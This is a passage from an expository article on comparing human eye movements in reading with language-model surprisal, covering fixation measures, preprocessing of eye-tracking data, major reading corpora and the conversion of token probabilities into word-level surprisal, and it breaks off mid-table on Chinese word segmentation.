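# Eye movements in reading as a benchmark for language models

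## How the eyes move in reading, and why models are compared with them

When people read, their eyes move along the lines of text in a series of jumps and stops. An eye tracker, which follows the eye with infrared light and a camera, records these to the millisecond, and psychologists use the recordings to work out which words readers find difficult. Since the 2000s, researchers have also compared the recordings with the output of language models, the programs that predict text piece by piece and now run chatbots. The researchers reason that if a model processes text in something like the way people do, readers should slow down on words the model considers improbable.

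### Stops and jumps

Readers take in text only while the eye is still, during pauses called fixations. The jump between two fixations is a saccade, which lasts about 20 to 40 milliseconds. The visual system suppresses its input during a saccade, so the page does not seem to move. A jump back to earlier text is a regressive saccade. Readers also pass over many words without fixating them, which is called skipping.

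*Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, which also summarises research on reading, puts a typical fixation in reading English at 225 to 250 milliseconds and a typical saccade at seven to nine letters. Regressive saccades make up 10 to 15% of the movements, and readers skip about 30% of the words. Fixation times vary widely. *Saccade length consistency during reading and shape-scanning* (2026) gives a mean of 219 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 122, so fixations of 100 or 340 milliseconds are not unusual.

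Newer recordings differ from the textbook figures in some respects. For *OneStop*, Berzak and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading short articles and compared the results with those from two older datasets. Participants read single sentences in CELER and an Agatha Christie novel in GECO.

| | OneStop | CELER | GECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fixation | 192 ms | 213 ms | not available |
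| Mean saccade length | 14.8 letters | 8.7 letters | not available |
| Share of saccades that are regressive | 23% | 27% | not available |
| Words skipped on the first pass | 55% | 36% | 52% |
| Words never fixated | 36% | 26% | 39% |

Some of the figures disagree only because they were counted differently. Readers may skip a word on the first pass and come back to it later, so the same recording can show half the words skipped or a third, depending on whether those words count. The long saccades in OneStop probably include the sweeps from the end of one line to the start of the next, which are mostly absent when people read single sentences. The share of regressive saccades is harder to determine. *Linguistic processes do not beat visuo-motor constraints* found 15%, well below the figures in the table. Its regressive saccades were also short, with a median of about 4.5 letters compared with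 8.4 for forward ones, so many of them cannot have gone further back than the previous word.

Readers also skip fewer words in languages with long words, and *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2* attributes the differences in skipping between languages to average word length. Most of what is known still comes from English. *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* (Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of eye-tracking papers on reading from 2000 to 2018. More than half dealt with English, and together they covered 28 languages. The MECO project has since added data from 654 readers in 13 languages.

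### The preview of the next word

Sharp vision covers only about two degrees around the point of fixation. The parafovea extends beyond that to about five degrees, and readers can still pick up some information about the letters there. Because attention is skewed in the direction of reading, readers draw information from about 15 letters ahead of the fixation point and only three behind it, according to *Linked linear mixed models*.

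Researchers measure what the forward part is worth with a trick called the boundary technique. *The impact of uninformative parafoveal masks on L1 and late L2 speakers* gives an example. The screen shows "The quick brown fox xxxxxx over the lazy dog", with an invisible boundary inside "fox". When the eye crosses the boundary, the computer replaces the row of x's with "jumped". The swap happens during a saccade, so the reader rarely notices it. Readers who had the real word in view beforehand then fixate it for less time, usually by 25 to 45 milliseconds according to *Do Readers Integrate Phonological Codes Across Saccades?*

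The time the eye spends on a word is therefore only part of the time the reader spends processing it. Readers begin processing "jumped" while still looking at "fox", and when they skip a word, the preview may be all they see of it.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) cites estimates that programming a saccade takes 110 to 150 milliseconds. If the eye leaves an average word within 250 milliseconds, the reader has looked directly at it for at most 140 milliseconds when programming begins. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (2023) describes how evidence built up for a more direct link between language processing and eye movements. Many researchers had long thought that the meaning of the text had little influence at that speed, and that the eyes ran largely on their own, steered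 by word length and motor noise, with at most a general adjustment for a difficult text. Language processing affects how long the eyes stay on a word much more than which words they skip, and comparisons with language models mostly use durations.

### What a language model computes, and surprisal

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Modern models work in tokens, which are often whole words but may be parts of words, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. After "The children went outside to", a good model will put most of the probability on "play". People behave as if they had a similar expectation. Smith and Levy (2013) use this sentence to illustrate the finding that readers get through "play" faster here than in a context where it is only a reasonable continuation.

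Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that was certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Surprisal theory says that the effort a word costs the reader is proportional to this number:

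effort(word) ∝ −log P(word | preceding words, wider context)

The proposal goes back to Hale (2001), *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, a short conference paper that won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. Hale's language model was a small grammar whose rules had probabilities estimated from a sample of parsed newspaper text. Hale proposed that readers maintain every grammatical analysis of a sentence at once, and that the effort of reading comes from ruling analyses out. The test case was "the horse raced past the barn fell", a garden-path sentence, whose beginning invites a reading that a later word rules out. Nearly everyone takes "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". In Hale's toy grammar, no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit, while "fell" has 5.9 bits because it rules out the main-verb analysis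 and leaves only a rare one.

*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2008) also arrives at surprisal, but by a different argument. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to each possible structure of the sentence, and a new word fits only some of them, whose probabilities add up to 1/8. The other structures drop to zero, and the probability of each remaining structure is multiplied by eight so that the total is one again. Relative entropy, the standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, averages the logarithm of that growth over the new distribution. Since every remaining structure grew eightfold, the relative entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, which is exactly the surprisal of the word. One attraction of this derivation is that readers need not make explicit guesses about the next word, because the processing difficulty comes from updating their interpretation of the sentence.

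The effect in real reading is small. Berzak and colleagues computed surprisal with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. With word length and frequency held constant, each extra bit of surprisal was associated with 1.2 milliseconds more on the first fixation and 6.7 milliseconds more in total reading time. Single fixations vary by a hundred milliseconds or more for many reasons, so the pattern appears only over many thousands of words.

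### From word pairs to neural networks

The earliest comparisons used a very simple language model, a table of how often one word follows another. McDonald and Shillcock, in *Lexical statistics, predictability, and eye movements*, took these frequencies from the British National Corpus and built pairs of sentences such as "One way to avoid confusion is..." and "One way to avoid discovery is...", where "confusion" follows "avoid" more often than "discovery" does. They matched the two nouns for length and frequency, and the sentences for how plausible other people found them. Readers' first fixations were shorter on the more likely noun, and the difference appeared from about 150 milliseconds. Skipping rates did not differ. The journal article, *Eye Movements Reveal the On-Line Computation of Lexical Probabilities During Reading*, suggested in 2003 that the brain uses such statistics to estimate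 upcoming words quickly and with little effort.

Levy thought this went too far, because word-pair probabilities correlate with the finer-grained expectations of a reader who understands the whole sentence. They could therefore predict reading times even if readers don't track word pairs. Levy pointed to a 2005 experiment by Frisson, Rayner and Pickering, in which the word-pair effect disappeared once they tightly controlled how predictable each word was from its full context.

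If full context matters, models that use more of it should predict reading times better, and at first they did. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared seven models on recordings of ten people reading newspaper editorials. Four of the models counted sequences of two to five words, one was a recurrent neural network (a network that carries a running memory of the text so far), and two combined the network with word counts. The better a model predicted the text, the more its surprisal helped to predict reading times, and the relation was nearly linear (R² = 0.94). Seven models, four of them from one family, are too few to establish a linear relation firmly, but *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) found the same trend in a wider set of neural models, with a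 less regular slope.

Later and larger models did not follow the pattern, and Michaelov and Levy (the same Levy as in the 2008 paper) now argue that reading times follow short-range word statistics after all. They argue this partly because readers must commit to the next saccade so early that they may not yet have worked out the whole sentence. They do not deny that longer context matters, but they expect its effect to be hard to see in ordinary, coherent text.

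### A measuring tool or a candidate reader

Researchers make these comparisons for two different purposes, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One reason to compare models with human eye movements is to learn about people. To test surprisal theory, a researcher needs the probability of every word in a long text. The traditional method is to have volunteers guess the next word, but as Goodkind and Bicknell explain, guessing gives poor estimates for words with a probability much below one in a hundred, and a corpus has tens of thousands of contexts. A language model can supply the probabilities instead, and it does not need to resemble a person as long as they are good enough. Models in 2018 predicted text worse than people do, so Goodkind and Bicknell tested whether this distorted the results. The estimated size of the surprisal effect hardly changed between their worst model and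 their best, which they took as grounds for trusting language models for this purpose.

The other purpose is to learn about the model. Here, a closer fit to reading data counts as evidence that a model is more human-like, and the same plot of seven models becomes a ranking of how human-like they are.

In the lecture *Going Beyond “Humanlike”*, Wilcox favors treating language models as instruments for psycholinguistics. People have fallible memories and talk to one another for a purpose, while a model has perfect recall over a limited stretch of text and learns by reducing its prediction error. Wilcox calls models "primarily statistical estimators". One case in the lecture shows why testing a theory of reading should be kept separate from judging a model. In an experiment where people chose words one at a time, without eye tracking, grammatical errors such as "The authors that liked the senator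 is kind" slowed them down about ten times as much as the models' surprisal predicted. Surprisal theory may be incomplete, or it may be right and people's probabilities may differ from the model's. The mismatch alone isn't enough to determine which, because testing the theory requires assuming that the model is sound, and judging the model requires assuming the theory.

The eye-movement literature uses "human-like" for claims of very different strength. The most modest is that the model's surprisal is high where readers slow down. A more specific claim concerns readers' jumps back to earlier words. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current models, compute weights that determine how much to draw on each earlier word, and the claim is that the heavily weighted words are the ones readers return to. The most ambitious claim is that the model's inner processing is like a reader's, building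 up an interpretation in corresponding steps.

Success on the modest claim does not establish the ambitious one, and surprisal theory explains why. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck," meaning that a model's internal workings affect its predictions about reading difficulty only through its word probabilities. Two models that work entirely differently but produce the same probabilities would fit the reading times equally well. Researchers who want to know about the workings have to look inside the model. Even then, Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026) advise caution in *Through the Looking Glass*, because gaze depends jointly on vision, motor control, the reader's task and language, and a model can predict it well by a mechanism no reader uses.

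## From eye recordings to targets

The raw output of an eye tracker is a long list of screen positions, one or two for every millisecond. The list doesn't mark words or fixations, so researchers work those out afterwards, in several steps. The result is a target, the number they will try to predict from a language model's output. It might be the time readers spent on a word, or whether they skipped it.

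Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) survey eye-tracking datasets in *Eye-tracking-while-reading* and keep the survey up to date online. They divide the processing of eye recordings into three stages: position samples, then fixations and saccades, then measures for each word. They warn that two labs can get quite different data from the same algorithm if they implement it differently or choose different settings.

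An invented recording makes the steps easier to follow. A reader sees the sentence "The hiker found the dog was friendly" on a single line. It is adapted from an example in Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, and it is a mild garden-path sentence: "the dog" looks like the thing the hiker found until "was" rules that out. The reader's fixations, in order, are:

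hiker 210 ms, found 230, dog 250, was 240, found 180, dog 200, was 190, friendly 260

The reader skips "The" and "the", reads as far as "was", jumps back to "found" and then reads to the end. The eight fixations total 1,760 milliseconds.

### Finding the fixations

Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) recorded 2,000 samples per second for *EMTeC*, so the first fixation on "was" would fill 480 rows of their data. Most of the other corpora use 1,000. One dataset in the survey by Jakobi and colleagues comes from ordinary webcams at about 25 samples per second. At that rate, the same fixation would fill only six rows, and its start and end would each be uncertain by up to 40 milliseconds.

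There are two common ways to find fixations. A dispersion algorithm groups consecutive samples while they stay inside a small window on the screen. A velocity algorithm finds the stretches of fast movement and treats what lies between them as fixations. Bolliger and colleagues used a velocity algorithm. They smoothed the eye's speed over five samples and marked anything above a threshold as a saccade. They set the threshold separately for each reader and text, so that noisier recordings got a higher one. They also removed anything faster than 500 degrees per second, because saccades in reading rarely reach that speed and such readings usually come from blinks. Computing the speed requires the distance from the eye to the screen, so other labs can't repeat this step properly unless that distance is published.

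Researchers also have to decide how to handle very short fixations. Timkey and colleagues merged any fixation under 80 milliseconds into a neighbouring one if it was within one character of it. Other labs set a minimum duration, and raising it from 50 to 150 milliseconds changes which fixations are counted.

Some targets are more sensitive to these settings than others. Suppose the algorithm mistook a twitch in the middle of the 250-millisecond fixation on "dog" for a saccade, and split the fixation into two of 120 and 130 milliseconds. The first fixation on "dog" would then last 120 milliseconds instead of 250, but their total duration would still be 250.

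### Putting them on the right line and word

During a session, the recorded positions drift from the true ones because the reader's head shifts a little, the pupils change size or the eyes water. When the text has several lines, a vertical error can put a fixation on the wrong line, so that its reading time is assigned to a word the reader wasn't looking at. Bolliger and colleagues show a recording that drifts upwards in the middle of the screen and downwards near the bottom, so no single shift could correct it.

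They moved the misplaced fixations by hand and released both the corrected and the uncorrected data. Manual correction is slow, and *Algorithms for the automated correction of vertical drift in eye-tracking data* warns that it is also prone to error, especially with readers who often jump back between lines. Automatic methods rely on assumptions about how people read. The "segment" algorithm, described in *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction*, assumes that the longest leftward sweeps are moves from one line to the next, so in a ten-line text it picks the nine longest. This assumption fails when a reader goes back to an earlier line. In *Combining automation and expertise*, Al Madi, Torra and colleagues (2025) had a person and an algorithm work together, and their 14 test users corrected recordings 44% faster than by hand, with no loss of accuracy.

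It is better to prevent the problem. For *OneStop*, Berzak and colleagues used triple line spacing and recalibrated the tracker whenever a reader failed to hold their gaze on a target at the start of a trial. Two of them checked 1,296 fixations and agreed that 3.7% were reading fixations on the wrong line. They had picked trials with few fixations, which are easier to judge, so the rate may be higher in trials with more. Showing one sentence at a time on a single line avoids the problem entirely.

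The next step is to assign each fixation to a word. Researchers usually draw a box around everything between two spaces, so a comma belongs to the word before it. Fixations on short words are the most likely to be assigned to the wrong word. In OneStop, the average calibration error was about seven tenths of a letter, which hardly matters for "friendly" but could matter for "was".

Some fixations are not part of reading. Many readers in EMTeC glanced at the middle or end of the text before starting, and Bolliger and colleagues deleted those glances by hand. Keeping them would have eliminated a large part of the data, because most measures count only the first pass over a word. A first pass requires that the reader has not yet looked at anything further on. If the invented reader had glanced at "friendly" before starting, none of the earlier words would have a first pass, even though the reading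 was the same.

### The reading measures

With the fixations on their words, the usual measures follow:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word during the first pass.
- Gaze duration, or first-pass duration, is the sum of all fixations on the word before the eye first leaves it.
- Go-past time runs from first fixating the word until the eye moves beyond it, and includes any rereading of earlier words.
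- Total reading time is the sum of all fixations on the word, whenever they occur.
- Skipping records whether the first pass went over the word without a fixation.
- A regressive saccade out means that the eye ended its first pass on the word by jumping back.

The invented recording gives these values, in milliseconds where they are times:

| | The | hiker | found | the | dog | was | friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
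| First fixation duration | – | 210 | 230 | – | 250 | 240 | 260 |
| Gaze duration | – | 210 | 230 | – | 250 | 240 | 260 |
| Go-past time | – | 210 | 230 | – | 250 | 810 | 260 |
| Total reading time | – | 210 | 410 | – | 450 | 430 | 260 |
| Skipped | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Regressive saccades out | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are the same only because this reader never fixated a word twice in a row. For "was", the go-past time is 240 + 180 + 200 + 190 = 810 milliseconds, since the eye doesn't move past the word until it lands on "friendly", and the total reading time is 240 + 190 = 430 milliseconds.

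The measures differ mainly in how they count the 570 milliseconds of rereading. Gaze duration leaves it out, so its row adds up to 1,190. The rows for go-past time and total reading time both add up to the full 1,760, but go-past time adds all of the rereading to "was", where the trouble presumably started, while total reading time adds it to the words the eye was actually on. A model that assigns "was" a high surprisal will therefore look much better on go-past time than on total reading time, where "dog" has the longest time in the sentence.

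Go-past time mixes readers who went straight on with readers who went back, so Timkey and colleagues split their measures by the direction of the saccade that leaves the word. None of the measures removes spillover, in which the difficulty of one word slows reading of the next, so some of the 260 milliseconds on "friendly" may be due to the difficulty of "was". Researchers usually deal with this by adding the properties of the previous word to the regression model.

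Anyone who takes ready-made measures from a corpus should check them against the fixations. EMTeC's list of definitions appears to swap the descriptions for the counts of incoming and outgoing regressive saccades. In the invented recording, "was" has the outgoing regression and "found" has the incoming one.

### What the exclusions remove

A skipped word has no reading time. EMTeC stores its duration as zero, while most analyses of durations leave the word out. The average gaze duration in the invented recording is 170 milliseconds with the zeros and 238 without them, so the two conventions can't be mixed.

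Dropping skipped words removes a lot of data. In *All together now*, which used recordings of people reading English, the skipping analysis had 48,257 data points from native speakers, but only 28,591 of them (about 59%) had a reading time. The figure was 70% for people reading English as a second language, because they skip less. Readers mostly skip short and common words, so the loss is not random. For this reason, some researchers treat skipping as a separate target. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* analyzed about 1.1 million observations for skipping and 593,000 for reading times.

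Analyses usually exclude more than skipped words. The OneStop analysis leaves out numbers, words with punctuation, words missing from the frequency list, and words at the beginning or end of a page. If the hiker sentence stood alone on the screen and ended with a full stop, only "hiker", "found", "dog" and "was" would remain. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) started with 2,532,799 word readings from OneStop and kept 1,157,609 (46%) after filtering.

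There are good reasons for most of these rules. For instance, the eye behaves differently at the edges of a line. But the rules also mean that a model said to "predict reading times" often does so for less than half of the words on the page. Excluding words next to punctuation also tends to remove the ends of clauses, where readers may be putting the sentence together.

Then there are the outliers. Some fixations are implausibly long because the tracker lost the eye or the reader's mind wandered, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line:

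| Study | Limit on gaze duration |
|---|---|
| *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* | drops words under 70 ms or over 900 ms |
| *All together now* | drops words over 1,000 ms |
| Timkey and colleagues | drop the whole trial if the critical word takes 2,000 ms or more |

Timkey and colleagues meant their sentences to be hard, so a very long gaze might well be genuine, and a generous limit makes sense. They were stricter about readers, excluding 56 of 424 for blinking too much or answering too many questions wrongly.

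According to *A multiverse analysis of cleaning and analyzing procedures of eye movement data*, researchers most often set limits from the data, removing fixations more than 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean. They may calculate that mean across all readers, for each reader, or for each reader in each condition. With a mean of 219 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 122, as in the recordings mentioned earlier, the upper limit is 524 or 585 milliseconds. The lower limit is below zero, so the rule removes only long fixations, which are where difficulty would show.

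### Single readers or the average reader

At this point researchers can average each word's values over all the readers, or keep every reading by every person as a separate observation.

Averaging across readers reduces noise, but what remains is still large compared with the surprisal effect of a millisecond or two per bit. First fixations in EMTeC have a standard deviation of about 100 milliseconds, so their average has a standard error of roughly 32 milliseconds if ten people fixate the word and 11 milliseconds if 84 do.

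The drawback of averaging is that the result may not describe any reader. Suppose a second person reads the hiker sentence without going back and spends 220 milliseconds on "was". The average gaze duration is 230, which is close to both readers' times. The average go-past time is 515, which is far from both, since one reader took 810 and the other 220. If a third person skips "was", the average gaze duration stays at 230 if the skip is excluded and drops to 153 if it counts as zero.

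With separate observations, the regression model can give each reader their own baseline, so that a slow reader doesn't make a text look difficult. Bolliger and colleagues analysed EMTeC in this way. But any single observation is mostly noise, and even a perfect model of the text would explain only a small part of the variation, so scores from averaged and unaveraged data are not comparable. I think of the averaged target as a property of the text and the separate observations as a record of behaviour. A language model that sees only the text is much more likely to predict the averages well.

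### Counting the jumps between words

All the measures so far attach a number to a word. To ask where the eye went from each word, researchers need a table with a row and a column for every word. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, built such tables by counting how often a reader's eye moved from one word to another. In the table for the invented recording, the row is the word the eye leaves and the column is the word it lands on:

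| From ↓ To → | The | hiker | found | the | dog | was | friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hiker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| friendly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight fixations give seven saccades. Six go forward and land above the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. The seventh, from "was" back to "found", lands below it, because "was" is the sixth row and "found" is the third column. Every backward saccade lands below the diagonal, since it goes from a later word to an earlier one. Gao and colleagues compared this lower triangle with the attention weights of language models, which also connect each word only to itself and earlier words.

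They used counts instead of durations to reduce the influence of other factors such as word length. That is reasonable, but the table no longer shows that the reader spent 240 milliseconds on "was" before going back, or which of the two moves from "found" to "dog" came first. Keeping only the lower triangle also removes the six forward saccades and leaves a single 1 among the 21 cells below the diagonal.

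So the target for one reader is nearly all zeros. Averaging over a group leaves fewer zeros. If three readers out of ten jumped once from "was" to "found", that cell becomes 0.3. The average is smoother and easier to predict, but it may contain a combination of jumps that no single reader made.

### The main corpora

Seven collections of recordings supply most of the data for these comparisons or illustrate what the others lack.

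| Corpus | Readers | Texts | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 English, 10 French | newspaper articles, about 51,500 words in English | English, French |
| Provo | 84 | 55 short passages, about 2,700 words | English |
| GECO | 14 English speakers, 19 Dutch-English bilinguals | an Agatha Christie novel, about 56,000 words | English, Dutch |
| MECO, first-language part | 1,189 | 12 encyclopedic texts per language | 22 languages |
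| OneStop | 360 | 30 newspaper articles, each in two versions | English |
| Reading Brain | 52 native speakers, 56 learners | 5 science articles, about 1,500 words | English |
| EMTeC | 107 | 42 short machine-written texts, each in 14 versions | English |

Dundee dates from 2003 and is still in use. Its English part contains articles from *The Independent*, and its strength is the variety of words and sentences. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* counts 408,439 fixations in it. But they come from only ten readers, too few to say much about readers in general. GECO is similar, but its participants read a whole novel, which makes it useful for testing how much a long context helps. Its public release has reading times for each word but no full scanpath, as *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* notes, so it can't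 be used to build a table of saccade counts.

Provo, by contrast, has many readers and few words. Its averages are fairly stable, and it comes with human predictability norms, which record people's guesses at the words. This makes it the natural choice for comparing a model's probabilities with people's expectations as well as their eye movements. But a result that depends on rare constructions is unlikely to show up in its 55 passages.

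MECO is for comparing languages. In its first wave, according to *Quantifying word informativeness and its impact on eye-movement reading behavior*, five of the twelve texts were translations of the same English originals, while the other seven matched only in topic. A difference between Finnish and Hebrew readers on those seven could come from the texts. There is also little text per language, about 2,100 words for English. A separate part of MECO covers people reading English as a second language, and *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) reports 1,106 such readers with 18 first languages. The same paper uses a new second-language companion to OneStop with 278 readers.

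OneStop is the largest English eye-movement corpus of native speakers, with 2.6 million word readings, more than all the earlier public ones combined. It is the best corpus for studying small effects or differences between people. Half of the participants saw the comprehension question before the text and searched for the answer as they read, so studies of ordinary reading should use the other 180. Each person read only a third of the articles.

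Gao and colleagues used the Reading Brain recordings, in which participants lay in a brain scanner and read one sentence at a time. Showing single sentences keeps the tables of saccade counts small and clean, but it prevents readers from jumping back to an earlier sentence. The scans allow a comparison with brain activity. The corpus has about 150 sentences of ten words each, which is a narrow base for claims about language models.

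Unlike the other corpora, EMTeC uses texts written by language models. Bolliger and colleagues gave 42 prompts to three models, using up to five rules for choosing the next word, and stored the probabilities, attention weights and internal states the models produced while writing. Readers didn't know that a machine had written the texts. The corpus is suited to comparing how a person reads a text with the computations that produced it, and to studying different kinds of text. The average gaze duration, for example, was 296 milliseconds in poems and 239 in fiction. However, each person read only one version of each text, so each version has just seven or eight readers.

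Because the corpora differ, a model that ranks first on one may not rank first on another. Velichkovsky and colleagues advise against attributing such a change in rank to differences in how well the models handle meaning, since the vocabulary, the readers and the preprocessing all affect the result.

*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests how well a program can infer facts about readers from their eye movements, such as whether they understood the text or have dyslexia. It does not rate language models on how closely they match human reading.

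## Getting a surprisal value for each word

Reading times are measured per word, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are often only parts of words. Researchers therefore have to convert the token probabilities into one surprisal value per word before comparing them with reading times. They also have to decide how much of the preceding text to give the model, and where to get the word frequencies that nearly every analysis includes as a control.

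### From tokens to words

The chain rule of probability gives the basic method. The probability of a word is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on:

P(word | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Suppose a model splits "hiker" into "hik" and "er". It gives "hik" a probability of 1/8 after "The", and "er" a probability of 1/2 after "The hik". The probability of the word is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, so its surprisal is 4 bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding the surprisals of the two tokens, 3 bits and 1 bit, also gives 4 bits.

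The model could also produce "hiker" from other tokens, such as "h" and "iker", so a complete calculation would add up the probabilities of all the splits. Most studies count only the standard split, because models give the others little probability.

### Where a word ends

Adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens gives the word's surprisal only if the tokens mark where the word ends. In many models, including GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open models popular in this research), the tokens mark only where a word begins, because these models attach each space to the start of the next word. For example, "I was a mat" becomes "I", "␣was", "␣a" and "␣mat", where ␣ stands for the space. The word may continue after "␣mat", since the next token could be "ron", making "matron".

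Oh and Schuler (2024) illustrate the problem in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. "I was a matron in France" is far more plausible than "I was a mat in France", but "matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", because the chain rule multiplies the probability of "␣mat" by that of "ron". Word probabilities can also add up to more than one. If a model were certain of "␣mat" and then of "ron", "mat" and "matron" would each get a probability of 1.

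The correction adds the space after the word and takes away the space before it, which now belongs to the previous word:

corrected P(word) = P(tokens of the word) × P(a space comes next | text up to and including the word) / P(a space comes next | text before the word)

The numbers in this example are invented. After "I was a", a space is practically certain to come next, and the token "␣mat" has a probability of 1/64. After "␣mat", the model assigns 7/8 to "ron" and a total of 1/8 to tokens that start with a space, including 1/32 to "␣in". After "matron" or "in", a space is again practically certain.

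| Surprisal | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 bits | 9 bits |
| matron | 6.2 bits | 6.2 bits |
| in, after "mat" | 5 bits | 2 bits |

The correction moves 3 bits from "in" to "mat", the odd word in the sentence, and leaves their total at 11 bits. Without the correction, a researcher would look for the slowdown on "in" instead of "mat".

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction at about the same time. They point out that the correction needs no extra run of the model and that many published reading studies had left it out.

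The effect on reading-time results is small, and its direction differs between the two papers. Pimentel and Meister found slightly better predictions on four English datasets. The gain was significant for only a few individual models but consistent across all the models together. Oh and Schuler found slightly worse predictions on two of the same datasets. They suspect the difference comes from the other predictors in the regression models.

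The correction matters more where a space is unexpected. Take the garden-path sentence "When the guest left the room turned cold", in which a comma after "left" would have prevented the misreading. GPT-2 gives a high probability to a comma after "room", so a plain space there is improbable. The uncorrected method adds the space's surprisal to "turned", and the corrected one adds it to "room". Oh and Schuler found that the correction lowered the slowdown that surprisal predicts on the two words after "turned". Where the space's surprisal goes also depends on what counts as a word. Pimentel and Meister note that researchers may let punctuation end a word as well. Either a comma or a space would then end "room", and most of the surprisal from the missing comma would stay on "turned".

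### Which units to use

Oh and Schuler's other reason for counting the space after a word, besides the arithmetic, is that readers can see that space in their preview and so are rarely in doubt about where the word ends. Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, reply that readers can see the space before the word just as well. Traditional eye-tracking studies count that space as part of the word, while corpora such as Provo and MECO divide the gap on the screen equally between the two words. A space in a string of characters can't be halved, so Giulianelli and colleagues treat which word it belongs to as an empirical question.

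One proposal is to convert the model so that it gives probabilities to characters. This means adding up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell a given string, which takes a lot of computation, so the method uses an approximation. Researchers can then compute the surprisal of any stretch of text, including one that ends in the middle of a token. Readers often see the first three letters of a word before they decide whether to skip it. In CELER, the surprisal of those three letters predicted skipping significantly better than the surprisal of the whole word. In Provo and MECO, the two predicted skipping about equally well.

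In surprisal theory, effort depends on the surprisal of a unit, but the theory doesn't define the units, and most studies use those of a tokenizer or corpus by default. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that researchers should choose the units first and then convert the model to fit them.

They also object to the 2024 correction because it treats "Hale" at the start of a text, where no space comes before it, as a different unit from "Hale" in the middle. The correction also relies on a fixed list of symbols that mark word boundaries, and no such list can work everywhere. A comma marks a boundary in "end, he said" but not in "1,000".

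To test how much the units matter, they used the raw fixations of 46 people reading the English texts in MECO to compute new reading times for each kind of unit. The "Penn Treebank words" follow the rules of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed text. These rules split "don't" into "do" and "n't" and separate most commas from the words before them. The table shows how much GPT-2's surprisal improved the fit of the regression model, in thousandths of a nat (the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit) per observation.

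| Unit | First fixation duration | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.55 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Words with the space before | 0.28 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| Words with the space after | 0.63 | 1.68 | 2.91 |
| Penn Treebank words | 0.81 | 2.13 | 3.24 |

Kiegeland and colleagues warn against comparing the rows, so these results don't show that Penn Treebank words are the best unit. Changing the units also changes the reading times, the number of observations and the control predictors. The two rows that differ only in the placement of the space come closest to a fair comparison, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. However, surprisal has a significant effect on first fixations when the space comes after the word but not when it comes before. Surprisal has no significant effect for single characters, which readers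 rarely fixate one by one.

The method needs raw fixations. A corpus released only as reading times per word, such as GECO, can't be cut up again.

### Chinese, where the boundaries cross

In English, where spaces separate words, a token nearly always fits within a single word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the tokenizer and the people who prepare a corpus each divide the same characters in their own way. Some sentences can be divided correctly in more than one way. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example 乒乓球拍卖完了, which can mean either that the ping-pong ball auction is over or that the ping-pong paddles are sold out, depending on how it is divided.

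In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out a procedure for three Chinese corpora: a detective novel (GECO-CN), news reports (HKP) and the encyclopedic texts of MECO. The procedure finds the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at both a word boundary in the corpus and a token boundary from the tokenizer. For example, the corpus divides 这些人才 ("these talents") into 这些 | 人才, while the tokenizer divides it into 这些人 | 才. The two divisions agree only at the outer edges, so all four characters become one span.

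| Share of spans | GECO-CN | HKP | MECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and token are the same | 50.4% | 79.7% | 62.9% |
| One word, several tokens | 27.9% | 6.2% | 27.1% |
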